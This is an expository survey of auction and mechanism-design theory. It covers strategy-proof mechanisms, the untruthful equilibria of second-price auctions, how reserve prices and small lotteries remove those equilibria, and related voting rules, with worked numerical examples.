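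| Ann's value | Bob's value | Probability | Strategy-proof | Alternative, if Bob thinks 18 at least as likely | Alternative, if Bob thinks 38 more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10 | 3/8 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 38 | 10 | 1/8 | −6 | 4 | 4 |
| 18 | 30 | 1/8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 38 | 30 | 3/8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | | | 3 | 4.25 | 5 |

The loss of 6 comes from Bob's temptation to lie. If his value is 10 and Ann's is 38, he sells her his half, which is worth 5 to him. He could get 15 for it by claiming a value of 30, so a strategy-proof broker has to pay him 15 for telling the truth. If Ann's value is 18, the same claim would make him buy her half, paying 15 for something worth 5 to him, so he is tempted to lie only when Ann's value is 38.

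The alternative gives Bob two options if his value is 10. He can sell his half for 5 whatever Ann's value is, or he can take the terms meant for a value of 30. Under those terms he gains 10 if Ann's value is 38 and loses 10 if it is 18, so he chooses them only if he thinks 38 is more likely. The broker makes at least 4 in every case and under every belief, so strategy-proof mechanisms don't even have a maxmin foundation here. If Ann could only buy and Bob could only sell, the foundation would hold with the same numbers. The foundation also fails in an auction Li describes where bidders with higher values have better alternatives to buying.

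Yamashita and Zhu (2018), in *On the Foundations of Ex Post Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, found a similar condition for interdependent values, where ex post incentive compatibility replaces strategy-proofness. Again assuming regularity, the foundation holds if the order of a bidder's types by willingness to pay never depends on what the others know, but it fails in general if that order can change.

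The order can easily change when a bidder has two pieces of private information. Suppose a painting's resale price will equal the higher of Ann's and Bob's estimates, and Ann also gets private pleasure from owning it. One type of Ann has an estimate of 6 and no pleasure, and another has an estimate of 2 and pleasure worth 2. If Bob's estimate is 2, the painting is worth 6 to the first type and 4 to the second. If his estimate is 6, it is worth 6 to the first type and 8 to the second.

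In such cases, Yamashita and Zhu construct a mechanism that earns strictly more than the best ex post incentive compatible one under every belief. The extra revenue can shrink towards zero as the beliefs vary, so the two mechanisms may have the same worst-case revenue. A foundation would then exist under Chung and Ely's mathematical definition but not under their verbal one. Yamashita and Zhu follow the verbal definition, which seems right, since a seller has no reason to keep a mechanism when another earns more under every belief.

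### Börgers's side bets

A rule with the best possible worst case can still be a poor choice, because another rule may have the same worst case and do better elsewhere. Tilman Börgers made this objection to Chung and Ely in 2017. According to the summary in *Undominated Mechanisms* (Börgers, Li and Wang, 2024), every strategy-proof mechanism in Chung and Ely's setting is dominated, meaning that some other mechanism does at least as well under all beliefs and strictly better under some.

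Börgers's construction uses bets between the bidders. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol bid in a strategy-proof auction. Ann is 90% sure that Carol's value is 2, and Bob is 90% sure that it is 1. The seller offers Ann and Bob a bet of 1 against each other on what Carol reports, and charges each of them 0.1. Each expects to gain 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7, so both accept and the seller earns an extra 0.2. The bet depends only on Carol's report, so it doesn't affect what Ann and Bob want to bid, and Carol has no stake in it. If Ann and Bob agree about Carol, they don't bet, and the seller earns no extra.

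Li reports two replies that Börgers himself pointed out. First, if the bidders can bet with each other without the seller, she can't charge them for betting. Second, if the seller considers only beliefs that rule out speculative betting, as a common prior does, the extra revenue disappears. The second reply brings back part of the assumption that Chung and Ely wanted to avoid. The first seems stronger in practice, though bidders who want to bet on a rival's sealed report would need the seller to reveal it.

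Li adds that a maxmin foundation is only a minimum requirement. If it fails, a single other mechanism beats the strategy-proof one under every assumption about beliefs, as in the broker's case. Börgers's objection shows that meeting the requirement doesn't settle the choice. A seller who holds the critical beliefs still has no reason to switch, but one who thinks bidders may well disagree about a rival would want to run the betting desk.

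Börgers and colleagues propose dominance as a test in its own right. They show that when the comparison is limited to strategy-proof auctions and the seller knows only the range of values, a second-price auction with a fixed reserve passes the test, but one with a randomly drawn reserve fails. Suppose the reserve is uniform between 0 and 0.75 and both bidders value the good at 0.3. The good sells with probability 0.4 at a price of 0.3, for an average revenue of 0.12. The seller could instead give each bidder a 0.4 chance of buying at 0.3, without giving anyone a reason to lie, and earn 0.24 on average. The improvement occurs only when the two values tie, so it is worth little to a seller who thinks exact ties are very unlikely.

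### A seller who does not know the distribution

Chung and Ely's seller needs to know the joint distribution of values to choose her prices. *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* (Bachrach, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) studies a seller who knows only a summary statistic. In the basic model, bidders are alike, with independent private values between 0 and 1, and the seller knows either the average of the highest value or the average of the second-highest.

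Bachrach and colleagues prove that two numbers are equal. The first is the most revenue that a strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee across all distributions that fit the statistic. The second is the lowest revenue, across the same distributions, that a seller can earn by using the best Bayesian mechanism for each one when the seller and the bidders know the distribution. No mechanism can guarantee more than the second number, provided that bidders can always avoid a loss by opting out.

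When the seller knows the average second-highest value, η, the proof for two bidders is short. A second-price auction with no reserve earns exactly η under every distribution consistent with that average. The rest of the proof is to find one such distribution under which even the best Bayesian mechanism earns no more than η.

1. Choose a number a between 0 and 1, and let each value be at least x with probability a/x, for every x from a to 1. A value of exactly 1 then has probability a.
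2. A price p offered to one bidder sells with probability a/p and earns a, whatever p is. For this reason economists call it an equal-revenue distribution.
3. The virtual value is zero for every value below 1, and it is 1 at a value of 1. By Myerson's theorem, the best mechanism earns the probability that at least one value is 1, which is 1 − (1 − a)² = 2a − a².
4. The average of the lower value is a + ∫ₐ¹ (a/x)² dx, which is also 2a − a².
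5. Choosing a so that 2a − a² = η completes the argument.

For instance, if η is 0.75, then a is 0.5. Under that distribution, a seller who knows everything about the values and a seller who knows nothing about them and sets no reserve both earn 0.75.

If the seller knows only the average highest value, a random reserve is optimal. She earns little without a reserve when one bidder has a high value and the others have low ones, or with a fixed reserve when many values lie just below it. Drawing the reserve at random spreads the risk between these cases. If she also knows the average second-highest value, she should set no reserve when that average is large enough relative to the first, and otherwise randomise. Börgers and colleagues showed that these random-reserve auctions are dominated, so a seller who adopts one could improve how it handles ties.

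The equality also holds for correlated values if the seller knows one of the two averages, because the worst distributions have no correlation that the seller could exploit by charging fees. In one of them, a single bidder's value has an equal-revenue distribution and all the other bidders value the good at zero.

This result and Chung and Ely's support strategy-proof auctions against different kinds of ignorance.

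| | Chung and Ely | Bachrach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The seller knows | The joint distribution of values | One or two averages |
| The bidders believe | Anything | The true distribution, which they all know |
| The worst case is over | Beliefs | Distributions of values |
| The strategy-proof rule is compared with | Any single mechanism, judged by its own worst case | The best mechanism for each distribution, at the distribution where it earns least |

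Neither result implies the other. Bachrach and colleagues assume a common prior that the seller doesn't know, so their Bayesian benchmark doesn't cover bidders with mistaken beliefs. But such mistakes don't affect the strategy-proof auctions the paper recommends.

### Choosing a voting rule

The designer of a voting rule usually can't use money, which makes strategy-proofness much more restrictive. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, if three or more options can win, only dictatorships are strategy-proof. Aanund Hylland extended the theorem in 1980 to rules that use lotteries. He assumed that an option wins if everybody ranks it first and never wins if everybody ranks it last. Under these assumptions, the only strategy-proof rules are random dictatorships, which pick a voter with fixed probabilities and select that voter's favourite option.

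Börgers and Smith (2014), in *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules*, separate two reasons for wanting a strategy-proof rule. Designers often write voting rules long before anyone knows who will use them, so a good rule shouldn't rely on assumptions about the voters' beliefs. It might also be good if voters could vote without thinking about one another. Börgers and Smith keep only the first requirement.

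Their rule, which Börgers and Smith (2012) set out in full in a working paper, adds a chance to compromise. Each voter submits a ranking and a list of acceptable options. If some options are on everyone's list, a randomly chosen voter's ranking decides among those. Otherwise the rule is an ordinary random dictatorship. Jobst Heitzig and Forest Simmons had proposed an almost identical rule.

Suppose Ann and Bob must choose a site for a museum. Ann's payoff is 1 for the north, 0.8 for the centre and 0 for the south, and Bob's payoffs are the reverse. If each is equally likely to be picked as dictator, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If the rule instead lets them list acceptable sites and both list the centre, the centre is chosen and each gets 0.8.

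Whether Ann should list the centre depends on what she believes about Bob. Suppose she thinks his favourite is the centre with probability p, and that otherwise he prefers the south and lists the centre too. If his favourite is the centre, listing it gives her the centre for certain, worth 0.8, while listing only the north gives her an even chance of the north or the centre, worth 0.9. Listing the centre therefore loses her 0.1 in this case, but it gains her 0.3 if Bob prefers the south. She should list it if p is below 0.75.

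By listing only her favourite, Ann can always do at least as well as under random dictatorship. So in any equilibrium every voter expects to do at least as well, whatever their beliefs, and in some situations every voter expects to do better. Börgers and Smith prove this for any random dictatorship in which no voter is certain to be picked. The result holds in every equilibrium where voters rank honestly, list their favourites as acceptable, and compromise when they know one another's preferences and some option is better for all of them.

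Voters can still regret a compromise. If Ann lists the centre and Bob's favourite turns out to be the centre, she gets 0.8 instead of 0.9. Börgers and Smith prove that under every rule other than random dictatorship, some voter sometimes does worse than under random dictatorship, given everybody's actual preferences. They assume that a voter's behaviour doesn't depend on how the theorist writes down the beliefs. The improvement is therefore real only if rules should be judged by what voters expect when they vote. A designer who thinks that voters' beliefs are often wrong may not want to judge rules this way, but if she judges them by actual preferences instead, she can't improve on random dictatorship.

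In *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, Zhang and Zhou (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. The designer has a prior over the voters' preferences but not over their beliefs, and she judges rules by their worst case. They find that with two options and no money, strategy-proof rules are optimal, in particular generalised forms of majority voting.

A designer choosing between two options could still use voters' beliefs. She could let Ann choose between a coin toss and getting her way only if Bob agrees with her, and Ann's choice would depend on how likely she thinks Bob is to agree. Zhang and Zhou's result implies that such menus can't improve the worst case. Their general method resembles that of Chung and Ely, whose theorem they extend. For each preference, they look for the belief that makes a voter hardest to keep honest, then check whether a rule that ignores beliefs is best when every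 voter holds the belief found for their preference.

The two results are compatible because Gibbard, Satterthwaite and Hylland's theorems apply only when there are at least three options. With two, majority voting is strategy-proof, so a designer doesn't have to choose between dictatorship and dependence on beliefs. There is also nothing to compromise on, because a voter who prefers one option never gains by accepting the other.

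Börgers and Smith call one rule better than another only if it does at least as well under all beliefs and better under some, whereas Zhang and Zhou compare worst cases, as Chung and Ely do. Another rule may still improve on the one with the best worst case in the way Börgers describes. With three or more options, the case for strategy-proof rules is much weaker, because the available strategy-proof rules are so poor.

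A designer who gives up strategy-proofness may still want to spare the voters some reasoning. Under the compromise rule, Ann has to guess what Bob will list, which depends on what he expects her to list. Börgers and Li (2017) define a class of "strategically simple" mechanisms, in which a participant who is confident that the others are rational needs only beliefs about their preferences, not about their beliefs. The class includes every strategy-proof mechanism and many others, which can be more flexible than strategy-proof mechanisms for voting and for trade between two people.

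## The untruthful equilibria of the second-price auction, and what a reserve price does to them

The revenue figures given so far for strategy-proof auctions are based on truthful bidding. In a second-price auction, truthful bidding is always a best choice, but it only weakly dominates other bids, so a bidder who is certain what her rivals will bid often has other best choices too. Some combinations of these choices are equilibria in which a bidder who doesn't value the painting most gets it for free.

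### One bid of 1 and the rest at 0

Ann, Bob and Carol have private values between 0 and 1 for the painting, and there is no reserve price. Ann bids 1 whatever her value is, and Bob and Carol bid 0. Ann wins and pays nothing, so no other bid would be better for her. Bob or Carol could win only by bidding at least 1, and would then pay 1 for something worth at most 1 to them. Nobody gains by changing their bid, even if the painting is worth 0.1 to Ann and 0.9 to Bob.

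The bidders have to agree that no value exceeds 1, but their other beliefs about one another's values don't matter. Each bid is still a best reply after all the values become known, so this is an ex post equilibrium, just like the truthful one. Blume, Heidhues and colleagues (2006), in *All Nash Equilibria of the Multi-Unit Vickrey Auction*, point out that with three or more bidders every equilibrium of the auction is ex post. So a designer who asks only for an equilibrium that holds whatever the bidders believe has no grounds for expecting the truthful one.

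If the bidders know each other's values, there are more such equilibria. *Secure Implementation*, a working paper by Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2003), gives an example with two bidders whose values are 7 and 5. It is an equilibrium for the bidder with value 5 to bid at least 7 and for his rival to bid at most 5. The bidder with value 5 then wins and pays at most 5, and his rival would have to pay at least 7 to beat him.

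These equilibria resemble the collusion in which Bob took 30 to bid zero, except that nobody pays Bob. *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions* (Graham and Marshall, 1987) shows that a ring's strategies in such an auction form a noncooperative equilibrium, so its members need no outside enforcement. But the rules don't determine who gets Ann's part, and Bob and Carol would each prefer it. These equilibria are probably most dangerous where the same bidders meet often and can take turns.

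### All the equilibria with three or more bidders

Blume and Heidhues (2004), in *All equilibria of the Vickrey auction*, find every equilibrium for three or more bidders with independent private values. They assume that every bidder's value can fall in any part of the same range. If that range is [0, 1], each equilibrium has a critical value c between 0 and 1.

- Anyone whose value is above c bids that value.
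- One particular bidder, say Ann, bids c whenever her value is below c.
- The others bid 0 whenever their values are below c.

When c is 0, everyone is truthful. When c is 1, Ann bids 1 and the others bid 0. For a case in between, suppose c is 0.5 and Bob's value is 0.4. Ann never bids less than 0.5, so Bob would have to pay at least 0.5 to win, and he loses nothing by bidding 0. If Ann's value is 0.4, her bid of 0.5 wins only when the other two both bid 0, so she never pays more than the painting is worth to her.

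The table shows the results for three bidders with values uniform on [0, 1]. The seller's average revenue is (1 − c⁴)/2. With probability 2c³/3, the painting goes to someone other than the bidder who values it most.

| Critical value c | Seller's average revenue | Chance that the wrong bidder wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

A critical value of 0.5 reduces the seller's revenue only slightly. She loses money when only Ann's value is above 0.5, because the others bid 0. She gains when only Bob's or only Carol's value is above 0.5, because the winner pays Ann's inflated bid of 0.5. With uniform values, this expected loss and gain cancel exactly, so the overall loss comes entirely from auctions in which all three values are below the critical value.

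With two bidders, there are many more equilibria. Suppose Ann bids 0.6 and Bob bids 0.3 whenever their own value is between 0.3 and 0.6, and each bids truthfully otherwise. Neither ever bids strictly between 0.3 and 0.6, so neither gains by moving a bid into that gap. Blume and colleagues note that two bidders can have any number of these gaps.

A third bidder removes these equilibria unless the gap starts at zero. If Carol also bids 0.3 when her value is in the gap, she and Bob sometimes tie at 0.3 when Ann's bid is lower, and either could gain by bidding slightly more. If Carol bids 0.6, she and Ann sometimes tie at 0.6 when Bob's bid is lower, and the winner pays more than the painting is worth to her. If Carol bids inside the gap, Ann may pay 0.5 for a painting worth 0.35 to her, and Bob may lose it at a price he would have paid. Ann and Bob then do better by bidding truthfully, which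 Blume and colleagues call a contagion effect. When the gap starts at zero, Bob and Carol can tie at 0 without wanting to raise their bids, because Ann always bids at least c.

### Would anyone make such a bid?

Most economists and computer scientists who mention these equilibria dismiss them because they require dominated bids. If Ann's value is 0.1 and the others bid 0, she earns as much by bidding 0.1 as by bidding 1. But if Bob bids 0.9 by mistake, she loses 0.8 by bidding 1. *Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions* (2012), which studies auctions for advertising slots, calls such an equilibrium "very artificial" and assumes that nobody bids above their value. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) checks that truthful bidding is still dominant when each bidder has a personal reserve price, and then considers only the truthful equilibrium.

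For one good with private values, this reply removes every untruthful equilibrium, since bidding one's value is the only undominated strategy. These equilibria are also doubtful because they depend on Ann taking part. If she might be absent, Bob and Carol could win with positive bids, so bidding 0 would no longer be best for them. Blume and colleagues report that Ron Holzman and Dov Monderer studied equilibria that survive the removal of any group of bidders, and that only the truthful one does in this auction.

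The reply is weaker when bidders must pay to take part. Guofu Tan and Okan Yilankaya found that such auctions can have equilibria in which bidders use different entry cutoffs and no one uses a dominated strategy. Suppose Ann's and Bob's values are each below x with probability x², and each must decide whether to pay 0.1 to bid without knowing whether the other will. Those who enter bid truthfully. In one equilibrium, both enter if their value is above 0.46. In another, Ann enters if her value is above 0.24 and Bob only if his is above 0.65. Bob then stays out with probability 0.65², or about 0.42, so with a value of 0.24 Ann earns 0.24 × 0.42 = 0.1 on average, which just covers her fee. Ann can therefore win with a value of 0.3 when Bob's is 0.6, because he expects too much competition from her to enter.

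*Auctions with Contract Design* (2026) gives another example, in which each bidder in a second-price auction also chooses between two actions. Both bidders' types are uniform on [0, 1]. In one equilibrium the bidders behave alike, and in another the first bidder switches actions at a type of 3/5 and the second at 2/5.

Selling several goods in separate second-price auctions also weakens the reply. Truthful bidding is then hard to define, because the worth of one item may depend on which others the bidder wins. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012) constructs an equilibrium in which nobody uses a dominated strategy, but the goods are worth just under 2 in total to the people who get them. The best allocation is worth about n, where n can be arbitrarily large. The paper therefore has to assume directly that bidders don't overbid.

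The reply also assumes that a bidder can see that one bid dominates another. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) models someone who holds several beliefs and prefers one option to another only if the first option's worst expected payoff exceeds the second's best. Suppose Ann's value is 100, and she thinks the highest rival bid is either certainly 60 or certainly 90. Bidding 100 earns her 40 or 10, and bidding 80 earns her 40 or 0. Her worst result from 100 is 10 and her best from 80 is 40, so she doesn't reject 80. For such a bidder, an interval of bids around the true value is undominated, and it shrinks as she considers fewer beliefs. Laboratory experiments also give some reason to doubt the assumption, since few people in them bid their exact values.

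### Secure implementation

A designer who doesn't want to rely on bidders avoiding dominated bids could look for rules without bad equilibria. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, call an outcome rule securely implementable if some mechanism gives every participant a dominant strategy and, when participants know each other's preferences, produces the intended outcome in all its Nash equilibria. They proposed this concept partly as a benchmark for laboratory experiments.

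A rule is securely implementable if and only if it is strategy-proof and has the rectangular property. Take any true values and any set of false reports. Suppose that each person, given the others' false reports, is indifferent between her own false report and the truth. The rectangular property then requires the outcome, including payments, to be the same whether everyone makes the false reports or everyone tells the truth.

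The second-price auction fails this test. Suppose two bidders have true values of 7 and 5 but report 3 and 9. The second bidder wins and pays 3. If the first bidder reported 7 instead, he would still lose. If the second reported 5 instead, he would still win and pay 3. Each is therefore indifferent between his report and the truth, but if both told the truth, the first bidder would win and pay 5.

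The property is sufficient. In any equilibrium, each person's report is a best reply, so it is at least as good for her as the truth. The truth is also at least as good for her as her report, because the rule is strategy-proof. Everyone is therefore indifferent between the two, and by the rectangular property the outcome is the one that truth-telling would have produced.

The same argument works when people don't know each other's preferences. In a Bayesian equilibrium, a person's strategy earns at least as much on average as telling the truth. But telling the truth earns at least as much as that strategy in every case, so the two must earn the same in every case she thinks possible. Saijo and colleagues conclude that a strategy-proof rule with the rectangular property gives the right outcome in all its equilibria, in every case that all the participants consider possible. This holds for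 any priors, even if they differ between people and the designer doesn't know them.

Many familiar strategy-proof rules have untruthful equilibria. Suppose Ann and Bob would each gain 5 from a public project, and the decision is made by the version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism in which people pay for the loss they cause others. If each reports a loss of 6, the project doesn't go ahead. Ann could reverse the decision by reporting a gain of 6 or more, but she would have to pay 6 for Bob's reported loss, which is more than the 5 she would gain. The same is true for Bob, so neither changes their report, and they miss a project that both want.

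Voting for the median position also has untruthful equilibria. If three voters all report the same position, no single voter can move the median, so any position can win in some equilibrium. The median rule is non-bossy, so non-bossiness isn't enough to make a strategy-proof rule secure. When each person has one favourite position on a line and likes other positions less the further they are from it, Saijo and colleagues prove that without payments every secure rule that selects a single outcome is dictatorial over the positions it can select.

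Most of the rules that pass choose something that can vary continuously. Suppose people have to agree on the size of a park, and each person's loss is the square of the difference between the chosen size and their ideal size. A Groves mechanism chooses the average of the reported ideals. Any change in one person's report changes the size, so a lie always hurts the liar, and truth-telling is the only equilibrium.

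A secure rule doesn't always make truth-telling strictly best. Saijo and colleagues also consider dividing a cake among people who can pay each other. Someone who wants so little cake that they get none can misstate their preferences slightly without affecting anyone, as long as the h term in the Groves payments is constant. But if tastes differ so much that the efficient division may give one person the whole cake, bad equilibria return, in which one person exaggerates and takes it all while the others report that they hardly want any.

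For decisions between two options, Saijo and colleagues prove that when values can be any number, no secure rule always picks the option with the higher total value, whatever payments it uses. They also find secure rules with worse outcomes, such as letting any one person veto a project.

Secure implementation also has a revelation principle, which says that if any mechanism securely implements a rule, the direct mechanism does too. Extra messages like Whitmeyer's C therefore can't make the second-price outcome secure. A designer who wants to remove the bad equilibria and keep truthful bidding dominant has to change the outcome a little.

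### Adding a reserve price

A reserve price is effective if some possible values are below it and some are above. Blume and Heidhues show that, in their setting, any effective reserve price leaves only one equilibrium, in which bidders with values below the reserve stay out and the others bid their values.

Suppose the reserve is 0.2. If Ann's value is 0.1, she no longer wants to bid 1, because she would pay at least 0.2 if she won. When she stays out, Bob can win at a price near the reserve, so he has a reason to bid if his value is 0.5. Carol has the same reason to bid, so Ann now risks paying one of their bids if she wins.

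1. Anyone whose value is below 0.2 stays out. Each bidder therefore has some chance of facing no rivals, so anyone whose value is above 0.2 bids.
2. Suppose that nobody ever bids between, say, 0.3 and 0.6. A bidder whose value is in this gap must then bid either 0.3 or less, or 0.6 or more.
3. With three bidders, at least two must sometimes choose the same side. Call them Bob and Carol. Ann's value is sometimes below 0.2, and then they compete only with each other.
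4. If both bid 0.3 or less, the loser could have won at a price below his value. If both bid 0.6 or more, the winner pays more than her value. Either way, one of them would do better to bid truthfully, so there can be no such gap.
5. Bids therefore occur throughout the range above 0.2. A bid by one person is a possible price for the other two, who do strictly best to bid their values wherever such prices can arise. Their bids then give the first person the same reason to be truthful.

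Without the reserve, the argument fails at step 3 because Ann's bid always keeps Bob and Carol from competing with each other.

The reserve can be tiny. With three uniform values and a reserve of 0.01, the painting stays unsold only when all three values are below 0.01, which happens once in a million auctions. Without the reserve, revenue could be anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on the equilibrium. With the reserve, the seller earns just over 0.5 on average. A seller who wants the most revenue should set Myerson's reserve of 0.5 anyway, which raises the average to 0.53 and also removes the bad equilibria. A small reserve is more useful to a public agency that wants the good to go to whoever values it most.

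The seller only has to choose a reserve above some of each bidder's possible values and below others, so she doesn't need to know how likely each value is. Anderson and Holmberg (2023) note in *Multi-Unit Auctions with Uncertain Supply and Single-Unit Demand* that the bidders can even disagree about the probabilities, as long as they all know which values are possible.

### When bad equilibria survive the reserve

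With only two bidders, an effective reserve isn't enough to rule out untruthful equilibria. Suppose the reserve is 0.2, and Ann and Bob both stay out if their values are below it. Otherwise, Ann bids 1 and Bob bids 0.2. When Ann bids, she wins and pays 0.2, which is never more than her value, so she has no reason to change her bid. Bob wins at 0.2 when Ann stays out, and he could win at other times only by paying 1. Ann can therefore win with a value of 0.3 when Bob's is 0.9. With uniform values, the seller earns 0.192 on average, compared with about 0.36 if both bid truthfully.

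Two bidders can be on opposite sides of every gap, with Ann always bidding high and Bob always bidding low. A third bidder would have to share a side with one of them.

Three bidders are also not enough for uniqueness if Bob and Carol are certain that Ann's value is above the reserve. Suppose everyone knows her value is at least 0.3, and the reserve is still 0.2. In one equilibrium, Ann bids 1, Bob and Carol stay out, and Ann wins and pays 0.2. Bob and Carol are sure that Ann will bid, so they see no chance of winning for less than 1. The seller can restore uniqueness by raising the reserve to, say, 0.35, so that all three bidders might have values below it.

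Bob and Carol's certainty has the same effect if it is wrong. If Ann's value is in fact 0.1, she stays out, and the painting goes unsold even if it is worth 0.9 to Bob. But if Bob and Carol think there is even a 1% chance that her value is below 0.2, staying out is no longer a best reply for them, and uniqueness returns. The incentive to bid is weak, since with a value of 0.9 Bob gains at most 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 on average by bidding. The theorem guarantees that he will respond to this amount, but a real bidder might not bother.

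Beliefs about beliefs matter as well. Suppose Bob and Carol do think that Ann's value might be below the reserve, but Ann is certain that they have ruled this out. She then expects them to stay out and sees no harm in bidding 1 when her value is 0.5. If Bob bids his value of 0.8, Ann wins, pays 0.8 and so loses 0.3. Ann and Bob are each playing a best reply to their own beliefs, so this can happen in equilibrium if the bidders don't share a prior.

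The reserve therefore works by making bidders unsure who will be competing. Truthful bidding is dominant whatever they believe, but the reserve rules out other equilibria only if bidders consider the necessary cases possible. A rule under which every lie lowers the bidder's expected payoff, such as one that adds a small lottery, would make truth-telling the only equilibrium whatever they believe.

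### Several units

The same problem appears when the seller has several identical units. In the multi-unit version of Vickrey's auction, bidders submit a bid for each unit they might want, and a bidder who wins k units pays the k highest losing bids of the others. *All equilibria of the multi-unit Vickrey auction* (Blume, Heidhues and colleagues, 2009) characterises the equilibria for three or more bidders who value each additional unit no more than the one before.

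Some of these equilibria have a critical value c, as with one good. Every bidder bids truthfully on units worth more than c to them. On units worth less than c to them, one bidder bids c and all the others bid 0. In the remaining equilibria, the number of bids at or above the highest possible value exactly equals the number of units, and all other bids are 0. With three units, Ann might make two of the high bids and Bob the third. They get all three units for nothing, and Carol gets none, because winning a unit would cost her at least as much as it could be worth. The high bids can be divided among the bidders in any way. Blume and colleagues find that any positive reserve price removes both kinds of untruthful equilibria.

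Governments and electricity markets often use a simpler uniform-price auction, in which all winners pay the same price, commonly the highest losing bid. This auction isn't strategy-proof for bidders who want several units, because one of their losing bids may set the price they pay for the units they win. Břeský shows that a reserve price can then raise both revenue and efficiency. Bidders understate the value of some units more than others, and a higher reserve makes them raise their bids on the units they understate most. More units then go to the people who value them most.

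Uniform-price auctions can also have equilibria in which the seller earns nothing. Burkett and Woodward (2020), in *Reserve prices eliminate low revenue equilibria in uniform price auctions*, find that a reserve price removes these equilibria when, for every bidder, the other bidders' total demand exceeds the supply. If this condition fails, there are equilibria in which the price almost always equals the reserve. The simplest case where it fails is the painting example with two bidders, because each bidder's only rival wants one painting, which equals the supply but doesn't exceed it. With three bidders the condition holds, since each has two rivals competing for one painting.

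Anderson and Holmberg study bidders who want at most one unit each, for whom truthful bidding is dominant. Suppose four people with values between 0 and 1 compete for two units. In one equilibrium, Ann and Bob always bid 1, Carol and Dave always bid 0, and the price is 0. Any of three small changes makes the truthful equilibrium unique when there are at least two units, there are at least two more bidders than units, and all the values have the same range.

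- A price floor means that Ann and Bob stay out when their values are below it, which gives Carol and Dave a chance to win.
- A price cap of 0.9 stops Ann and Bob from bidding more than 0.9. Carol can then match them when her value is 0.95, and she sometimes wins at a profit. A maximum price can therefore raise the seller's revenue.
- A small chance that the seller will offer three units gives Carol and Dave something to compete for.

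A price cap doesn't remove the bad equilibria when the seller has a single painting, because Ann can choose a critical value below the cap. If there are at least three bidders and exactly one more bidder than units, a cap works but a floor doesn't. If bidders' values have different ranges, the seller may need both, because the bad equilibria can reappear among very low or very high values that only some bidders could have.

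Other rule changes can help. *Modifying the Uniform-Price Auction to Eliminate 'Collusive-Seeming Equilibria'* (McAdams, 2002) shows that splitting a small amount of cash among bidders who get less than they asked for at the final price removes these equilibria. *Uniform-Price Auctions with a Last Accepted Bid Pricing Rule* (Burkett and Woodward, 2020) suggests setting the price at the lowest winning bid, which gives a unique equilibrium in their model.

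Tiny changes may not be enough when some bidders are large. New York's electricity system operator buys generating capacity in uniform-price auctions, and Sebastian Schwenen found 55 outcomes at what appeared to be the collusive price. According to Anderson and Holmberg, Schwenen's simulations suggest that a price floor at a quarter of the net cost of building a new gas plant would have prevented 10 of them, and a floor at three quarters would have prevented 37. The dominant suppliers could move the price by themselves, so they could gain by holding back capacity, and they sometimes did so even when the floor was above their costs. Nobody can move the price alone in an auction where each bidder wants only one unit and bids truthfully.

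## A small lottery that makes truthful bidding strictly best

A reserve price removes the untruthful equilibria of a second-price auction only if bidders think their rivals might stay out. Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*, describe a change that works whatever bidders believe about one another. The seller almost always runs the second-price auction, but with a small probability ε she runs a lottery in which every misreport lowers the bidder's expected payoff. They designed the mechanism for bidders whose values may depend on each other's information, but it is simplest with private values.

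### The lottery

Suppose there are I bidders with private values between 0 and 1, and each reports a number in that range. In the lottery, a bidder who reports r gets the painting with probability r/I and pays r²/(2I) on average.

The seller can produce these numbers by picking one bidder at random, drawing a price uniformly between 0 and 1, and selling to that bidder at that price if the bidder reported at least that much. Ann is picked with probability 1/I, the price is below her report r with probability r, and it averages r/2 when she buys. If she reports less than her value, she sometimes fails to buy at a price below her value, and if she reports more, she sometimes buys at a price above it. In the second-price auction, a misreport hurts her only if the highest rival bid falls between her report and her value. In the lottery, the price can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so any misreport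 lowers her expected payoff.

If Ann's value is v, her expected payoff in the lottery is

vr/I − r²/(2I) = v²/(2I) − (v − r)²/(2I).

Truth-telling earns v²/(2I) in the lottery, and reporting r instead of v earns (v − r)²/(2I) less. Since the lottery takes place with probability ε, the expected loss from misreporting in it is ε(v − r)²/(2I).

Now add the auction. Let A(r, s) be Ann's payoff in the second-price auction when she reports r and the highest rival report is s. Her total loss from reporting r instead of v is

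(1 − ε)[A(v, s) − A(r, s)] + ε(v − r)²/(2I).

The first term is never negative, by Vickrey's argument, and the second is positive whenever r ≠ v. So truth-telling is strictly better than any other report for every s, which means the combined rule is strictly strategy-proof.

The table gives the minimum loss from various reports for a bidder with value 0.6, with two bidders and ε = 0.05. The last column rescales the losses to a painting worth at most $10,000.

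| Report | Least expected loss | For a $10,000 painting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0045 | $45 |
| 0.3 | 0.0011 | $11.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | $1.25 |
| 0.6 | 0 | $0 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | $20 |

### Undoing the bad equilibrium

Suppose Ann's value is 0.1 and Bob's is 0.6, but Ann bids 1 and Bob bids 0. This is an equilibrium in an ordinary second-price auction with no reserve.

With the lottery added, Bob still can't profitably beat Ann's bid of 1 in the auction, but he now gains 0.0045 by raising his report from 0 to 0.6. If Ann lowers her report to 0.1 while Bob's is still 0, she still wins the auction for nothing and saves 0.05 × 0.9²/4, or about 0.01, in the lottery. Each gains by switching to a truthful report even if the other doesn't switch. Once both report truthfully, Bob wins the auction and pays 0.1.

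The same reasoning removes all the other untruthful equilibria of the second-price auction, including those between two bidders that survive a reserve price.

### Any beliefs at all

A report is rationalizable if it survives repeated rounds of deletion. The first round deletes, for each possible value, every report that is not a best reply to any belief about the rivals' values and reports. Each later round does the same but allows only beliefs in which rivals use the reports that are left, until there is nothing more to delete. In the lottery auction, the first round leaves only the truthful report, because truth-telling is the unique best reply to every combination of rival reports and therefore to every belief about them.

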